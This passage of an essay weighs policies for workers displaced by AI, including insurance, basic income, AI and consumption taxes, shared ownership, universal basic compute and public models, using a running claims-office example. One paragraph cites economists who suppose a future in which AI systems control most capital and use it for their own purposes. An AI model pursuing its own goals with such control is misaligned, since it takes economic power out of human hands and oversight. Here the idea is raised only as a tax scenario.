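India and the Philippines are exceptions because many people there do office work for foreign companies, such as answering calls, entering data and processing claims. For them, their own access to AI matters less than whether those companies have it.

Low wages protect workers from being replaced by AI at first. In the claims office, AI that did the work of four clerks cost $60,000 a year, or $15,000 per clerk. If the office had sent its claims to clerks in Manila for $8,000 a year each, it would have had no reason to buy the AI. But if the price of the AI halves each year, as the OECD's index did, it falls to $7,500 per clerk within a year, which is less than the clerks in Manila cost.

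After two years, using the AI to do the work of four people in Manila would cost $15,000. The office could dismiss them and save their combined pay of $32,000. The AI supplier would get $15,000 of that, and the office or its customers would get the other $17,000. The supplier, the office and its customers are all in the United States, where the Philippine government cannot tax them to compensate the four workers.

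Manila could also end up with more work than before. Once AI does the routine part of a claim, the six remaining jobs cost $30 a claim in the United States but less than $5 in Manila, so some American offices might send those jobs abroad. This is less likely if the remaining work consists of difficult phone calls and decisions that the law requires a local person to make. It also stops being possible if AI can do the whole job because, as Under Development points out, the work would then need no people in any country.

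The American layoff counts and payroll records would not show whether any of this has begun.

### Licence fees and ownership in Britain

Even a rich country with good access can lose money to the country that owns the AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an example based on the United Kingdom. In the example, robots take over much of the routine work and AI takes over nearly all of the thinking work. A foreign company owns the AI and charges British firms a licence fee above what the computing costs. This fee is a rent, set at a quarter of the value added by the thinking half of the economy. In the long run, it comes to 13.1% of the country's total output.

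British corporation tax collects almost nothing from the fees firms pay for AI. If a firm makes £100 before paying for its AI and the fee is £100, it has no profit left to tax. The AI company then spends much of its fee income on shares in British businesses. Unless Britain taxes the fee, foreign owners end up with 69% of the country's capital.

| Policy | Tax revenue, share of output | Foreign share of capital |
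|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Most AI servers abroad instead of in Britain | 0% | 69% |

*Long-run averages in the simulation, except the last column, which gives the position at the end.*

A tax on robots does little because most of the lasting profit comes from the AI. Taxing the licence fee as it leaves the country works best at keeping British businesses British-owned, but tax treaties usually cap such taxes well below 30%. Britain already has a 2% levy on some digital companies' revenue, and similar levies have angered the United States.

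In this scenario, Britain is poorer than it would be if the AI's owners lived there, but its wealth is more equally distributed. The Gini coefficient is 0.54 with foreign owners and 0.60 with domestic ones, because the people who gain most live abroad.

The 13.1% follows from Wossnig's assumptions about the fee, which Wossnig says nobody has estimated from data. The AI companies were mostly losing money when the paper came out, so the rent does not exist yet. For comparison, Anthropic's worldwide sales equal about 0.2% of US GDP. A fee that large would also need a supplier with little competition, and the OECD's figures show prices falling and more companies reaching the frontier. Wossnig argues that the fee might grow to a quarter of output or more if the market became concentrated and AI did whole jobs.

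The 69% figure is even less reliable. In the main simulation, the foreign company can spend its British income only on British assets. In reality it could buy British goods or services instead, and Britain would then lose income without losing its companies. The ranking of the taxes holds despite these objections. A country that imports its AI and wants to compensate displaced clerks will have to tax the fee or the sales, because the profit will be in another country.

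### Trading data centres for access

Leicht's plan, which he detailed on 80,000 Hours, is for allies like Britain to host data centres in return for guaranteed access to AI models. American AI companies face local opposition to data centres at home, so an ally could offer them sites and electricity. In return, the companies would promise in writing to sell the ally every model they sell to the general public in America, as soon as it goes on sale there.

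An ally can bargain by offering speed. A large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, so Leicht thinks a country that could provide a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good chance of a deal. He would rather countries negotiated with the companies than with Washington. After Britain made a technology agreement with the US government, the Americans brought food safety standards into the talks. A company that had spent billions on a foreign data centre would also have reason to lobby against restrictions.

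Tom Reed, the interviewer, doubted that lobbying would help. He cited a Wired report that Washington issued the June order partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company. Leicht replied that the order was a poor test because nobody, including Americans, had Fable for those 19 days.

This is true, but only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The order was aimed at foreigners. Once AI companies check customers' identities more strictly, as Leicht expects, a similar order would leave an office in Ohio with the newest model and cut off one in Manchester. The contract he proposes might offer very little protection in that case, since a company cannot keep a promise that its government forbids. Leicht accepts that the contract would protect mainly against commercial favouritism. To get a model like Mythos, a country would also have to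 meet American security standards, including on its companies' ties to China.

The surest alternative is for allies to build their own frontier model. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require roughly 3 million advanced chips, which the US government could stop Nvidia from selling to them. He doesn't expect them to build one.

In Wossnig's simulation, moving the servers in or out of Britain changed neither the licence fee nor who owned the capital in the long run. This suggests that hosting a data centre could give British workers the same model as American workers, but the profit would still go to America. Poorer countries can seldom offer to host one in return for access. Many of them lack a gigawatt of reliable power, and a government that found one would have good reason to connect homes and hospitals first.

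## Would money, shares or access do more for displaced workers?

A clerk who loses a $50,000 job needs money within weeks. Insurance for lost pay could provide some of it at a modest cost. Shares usually take years to build up, and access to a good AI model doesn't guarantee any income. But insurance replaces earlier earnings, so it gives nothing to people who were never hired. It also runs out, which matters most to a clerk who can't find similar work.

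Suppose the clerk is out of work for six months and then finds a job at $40,000. Over three years the clerk loses $50,000, half of it while unemployed and half through lower pay.

### Insurance for lost pay

Unemployment insurance in the US generally pays about half a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The clerk would get at most $12,500. The programme already exists, and nobody has to prove that AI caused the job loss. But the payments stop when the clerk takes the job at $40,000.

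Wage insurance covers part of the drop in pay after that. The US had a small scheme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could get half the difference in pay for up to two years, which would be $5,000 a year for this clerk. The scheme has lapsed, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot use it.

The table adds a hypothetical law that makes employers pay three months' severance.

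| Payment | Amount | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance | $12,500 | On leaving | The employer |
| Unemployment insurance | Up to $12,500 | First six months | Employers, through payroll taxes |
| Wage insurance | $10,000 | Next two years | Taxpayers |
| Total | Up to $35,000 | | |

Wage insurance would replace up to 70% of the clerk's three-year loss. If a million people a year qualified on the same terms, it would cost about $10 billion a year. Severance for all four clerks would cost the claims office a one-time $50,000, and the office saves $140,000 a year.

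Dynan and colleagues cite research on the trade scheme which found that people who qualified were more likely to be working than similar people who did not, and that their long-run earnings were about the same. These findings contradict the worry that wage insurance encourages people to settle for bad jobs.

Deciding who should qualify is harder. A scheme only for people who lost jobs to AI would need to establish why each person was let go. California will soon have some information on this, because a law announced in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. But employers might answer differently if the answer cost them money, and the disclosures would not cover small layoffs, such as the loss of four clerks. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a scheme could instead cover mass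 layoffs or shrinking occupations, whatever the cause.

Wage insurance also pays only people who find another job, and only for a while. A 55-year-old who earns $10,000 less every year until 65 loses $100,000 and gets back a tenth of it. Retraining might reduce the loss, but American programmes have had mixed results. The most effective ones prepare people for jobs local employers are trying to fill.

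### A payment for everyone

A universal basic income would continue for as long as the clerk needed it. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest.

Taxes on wages could not pay for this if AI replaced most labour. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of the economy's output:

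maximum revenue = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how much people cut their hours when their after-tax pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 20% lowers the maximum from 46% of output to 18%.

They would rely more on taxing what people buy. A steady tax on spending does not change the reward for saving. With a 25% tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. Invested at 5%, it buys $84 worth next year, still 5% more. A tax on investment returns would reduce that reward. A spending tax also reaches people who live on wealth they already have.

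Consumption is about two-thirds of a $32 trillion economy, so the basic income would need a consumption tax of about 24%. If the clerk spends all of her $40,000 pay and the $15,000, she can buy as much as about $44,400 would have bought before the tax, a gain of $4,400 a year. People who used to spend more than about $62,500 a year would be worse off.

These figures assume that nobody works less or evades the tax. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all existing US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. Funding the basic income as well would raise the rate above 60%, and many people would then try to evade the tax by paying cash. The tax also misses owners who keep reinvesting, and Trammell and Patel expect those people to end up with most of the wealth.

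### Should governments tax AI?

A tax on AI could fund payments to displaced workers, but Korinek and Lockwood would mostly exempt businesses from it at first. They argue that taxing AI used in production, like taxing any other machine, makes goods more expensive to produce and discourages investment. Under their plan, a tax on tokens would apply to a displaced clerk's own chatbot but not to the system that replaced the clerk. The government would tax the gains when people spent them.

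That argument is strong against a high tax but weaker against a low one. A 20% tax would raise the cost of the office's AI from $60,000 to $72,000, still far less than the $200,000 of wages it would replace. The tax would change a firm's decision only where AI saved little money, so the economy would lose little if the firm did without it. Twenty percent of Anthropic's current annual revenue is about $13.6 billion, which would cover the $10 billion wage insurance scheme but would come to only $40 for each American.

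Rents are a better target for taxation. If a supplier charged $160,000 for a service that it would provide for $60,000, the government could tax away most of the extra $100,000 without losing the service. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing rents in principle but admit that they are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

They also consider a distant future in which AI systems control most capital and use it for their own purposes. A tax on human spending would then miss most of the economy, so they would tax the AI systems' capital directly. The rate in their simplest model is about 4% a year, the same rate at which people are thought to discount the future.

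*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that taxing AI becomes optimal once people who do cognitive work start to consider manual jobs. Before then, subsidising it is optimal in the paper's model.

A government can see what people earn but not what they could earn. Suppose a clerk makes $50,000 and a warehouse worker makes $35,000 for the same hours. If the government taxes the clerk heavily to help the warehouse worker, the clerk may prefer to work 70% of the hours, earn $35,000 and receive help too. If AI lowers clerks' pay to $40,000, the clerk has to work 87.5% of the hours to earn $35,000, so cutting hours is less tempting. The government can then redistribute more, which is a reason to subsidise AI.

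Now suppose AI pushes clerks' pay down to $28,000. The government wants to help clerks by taxing warehouse workers, who can match a clerk's income by working 80% of the hours. If further progress in AI cuts clerks' pay to $21,000, warehouse workers can match it by working only 60% of the hours. AI now makes it harder to help clerks, so the government should tax AI.

The result depends on the assumption that AI always lowers cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay. In the model, nobody loses a job or changes occupation, and there is no estimate of how high the tax should be. Office and professional work still pays better on average than manual work in the US, so the model gives little support for taxing AI today.

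### Capital flight and foreign owners

In September the same economists compared a wider range of policies in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). They conclude that if AI can do all essential work, the best ways to reduce inequality are to spread ownership of capital or to tax capital and pay everyone a basic income. They find a token tax least effective in the long run. AI software is easy to copy, so they expect the scarce chips and robots it runs on to earn nearly all the income.

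They rank capital taxes above consumption taxes partly because, unlike Korinek and Lockwood, they compare how much each policy would reduce income inequality and leave out most of its effect on saving and investment. Their prediction about tokens may take a long time to come true. Token prices have been falling fast, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year.

If only one country taxes capital, the capital may move abroad. Dynan and colleagues expect that country to raise less money and lose more growth than if governments acted together. Governments could instead tax things that are hard to move or hide, such as land and the electricity data centres use, which is already metered. But natural resources earn only a small part of all income, and a company can build its next data centre somewhere with cheaper power.

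Another reply is to base the charge on sales. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal for companies to pay into a public fund according to how much they sell in the country. A clerk in Portugal could then receive part of what Portuguese firms pay for American AI, wherever its owners and servers are. On its own, a scheme that gave everyone shares in Portuguese companies would leave out the American company whose product replaced the clerk.

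### Shares for the clerk

An essay in The New Republic argues that displaced workers should own the machines that replaced them. It says a cheque can replace their pay but not the identity they got from work.

For instance, the ten clerks might have owned the claims office when the AI arrived. If four of them lost their jobs but kept their shares, and the office had no competitors, each of the ten would receive $14,000 a year from the savings. A dismissed clerk who found a new job at $40,000 would then have $54,000 a year, more than before.

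They might prefer to keep all ten and work three days a week. After paying for the AI, the office would have $440,000 to divide, or $44,000 each. California already has a Work Sharing programme as an alternative to layoffs, though few firms use it.

If the office has strong competitors, the cost savings go to the insurers and the shares pay no extra profit. The ten could still share the work, but each would earn $30,000 for the three days. Owning the office also ties a clerk's savings to the same business as the job, so the clerk could lose both to a rival with better AI. Unless the previous owner gives the office away, the clerks also have to find the money to buy it.

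Shares in the AI supplier would be a better hedge, because they should gain value if AI replaces more people. But $12,500 of severance paid in shares would bring in only $625 a year at 5%. The clerk would need $200,000 in shares to make up the $10,000 drop in pay.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for "universal basic capital" in a speech on 19 May, saying, "We don't need charity. We need ownership," according to NCEO, an employee-ownership organisation. Two days later, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), Newsom told the state's labour agency to review severance and payments in stock for displaced workers by 17 November. Another office must look for ways to support worker-owned companies. The order does not mention universal basic capital and creates no rights. In September, Newsom signed several laws on AI at work, but the worker protections in the Governor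 of California's announcement do not include severance or shares.

Universal basic capital means giving everyone a stake in companies, especially AI companies. The Sanders fund would be one version. His office estimates that it would be worth about $20,000 per person, and it would pay each person about $1,000 a year. A government could also buy shares at market prices, which should discourage investors less than taking the shares would. If it spent $350 billion a year, it would need twenty years to buy $20,000 of shares for every American, even if prices never rose.

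It matters whether people can sell their shares. A clerk who sold $20,000 of shares after losing a job would replace almost five months' pay but would then have no dividend. Growiec and colleagues want the holdings to be non-transferable, because otherwise the rich would gradually end up owning them again. Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which people could cash in part of their stake after certain life events, and losing a job could be one of them.

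Korinek and Lockwood see universal basic capital as insurance, because the shares should be worth most if AI takes over most work. Dynan and colleagues add that a future Congress could cut a tax more easily than give away the public's shares, and that companies work hard to avoid taxes but usually want to pay their shareholders.

I doubt that dividends would do much for a clerk's sense of identity. Dynan and colleagues cite an experiment in a refugee camp in which paid work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those with jobs would have kept working for a time without pay. A refugee camp is an unusual setting, but a dividend from a distant company is much more like cash than like a job.

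### A slice of computing power

Sam Altman paid for an experiment that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. He has since grown less keen on basic income, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. On a podcast quoted by TechSpot, he wondered instead about "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a portion of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away.

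At today's scale, each person's portion would be small. Anthropic's sales are about $68 billion a year, so an equal share of everything it sells would be worth about $200 to each American. Giving every American $10,000 of computing a year would take about fifty times what Anthropic now sells.

A clerk might earn far more by using the computing than by selling it. The clerk who works from home makes $50,000 by using $10,000 of AI to handle about 1,667 claims a year at $36 each. But other people can rent the same model, and if their next best job pays $40,000, they will keep setting up in business until claims handling pays no better. That happens when the price reaches $30 a claim:

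1,667 × $30 − $10,000 ≈ $40,000

Now suppose the government gives every clerk the computing for free but bans them from selling it. Competition then makes them all cut their prices by another $6. The clerk still earns $40,000, and the insurers receive the whole $10,000 subsidy.

If people can sell their computing, the clerk keeps the subsidy. Anyone who uses it for claims gives up the $10,000 they could have sold it for, so nobody will work for less than $30 a claim. The clerk ends up with $50,000, and so does someone who sells the computing and takes the $40,000 job. Universal basic compute therefore helps displaced workers mainly when it works like a basic income. It is also riskier than cash, because the value of a slice depends on the price of computing, and a slice of one model may be worth little once a better one comes out.

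A claims clerk who uses AI needs something competitors lack, such as loyal customers or unusual judgement, to earn more than they would in their next best job. Without that, demand for claims handling has to grow enough to raise clerks' pay generally.

### AI built by the public

Sanders and Schneier would treat who gets the money and who shapes the technology as separate questions. They would share the gains through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy data centres use. Public institutions would also build and run their own AI models, and private companies would have to match or beat them to win customers. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss researchers and public servants built with existing public supercomputers and properly licensed data. It performs much worse than the best commercial models, but its developers disclose far more about how it works.

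A public model, like an open-weight one, would limit what a sole private supplier could charge the claims office. The office or the insurers would gain, but the four clerks would still be out of work. Cheaper AI might also lead other offices to dismiss people.

Public AI would give the clerk at home a tool that no company or foreign government could suddenly withdraw. But free open-weight models already offer much of that protection, and a public model that kept up with the strongest private ones would cost far more than Apertus. Sanders and Schneier present public AI as a way to influence how companies behave, and do not claim it would replace anyone's wages.

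### A job that nobody offered

A 23-year-old who would once have become a claims clerk at $50,000 might now work as a home health aide at $35,000. This person earns $15,000 a year less but has no former salary to insure and no former employer to pay severance. Most of the evidence of job losses so far concerns people in this position.

| Remedy | Dismissed clerk, now earning $40,000 | Person never hired, earning $35,000 | How soon |
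|---|---|---|---|
| Severance and both kinds of insurance | Up to $35,000 over about three years | 0 | From the first weeks, once the laws exist |
| Shares in a worker-owned office | 0 to $14,000 a year | 0 | At once, if the clerk already owns them |
| $20,000 of AI shares for everyone | $1,000 a year | $1,000 a year | Once the companies pay dividends |
| $15,000 basic income, after the 24% tax | $4,400 a year | $5,300 a year | Once Congress passes the tax |
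| Equal share of Anthropic's computing | $200 a year | $200 a year | No scheme exists |

*The range for the worker-owned office runs from strong competition to none.*

The universal schemes cover both people, but they spread the money so widely that neither gets close to the old salary. Raising the payments would require much higher taxes or much more valuable AI companies. The New Republic essay expresses hope that displaced workers will organise to demand a share, but also explains why they may not. Steelworkers shared a workplace and a trade, while people who never enter a profession have no colleagues to organise with.

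A government could instead try to get employers to hire beginners. Dynan and colleagues note that abolishing payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15% cheaper to employ. That would not save the claims job, because the AI does a clerk's work for $15,000. To match that price, a subsidy would have to cover about 70% of a beginner's $50,000 salary.

There is still a case for paying part of the cost of training junior staff. They have traditionally done enough routine work to justify their wages while they learned to do harder things. Once AI does the routine work, training them becomes purely a cost to the firm, and they may leave for another firm once trained. Insurers will all want experienced clerks in ten years' time, but each would rather its rivals paid to train them.
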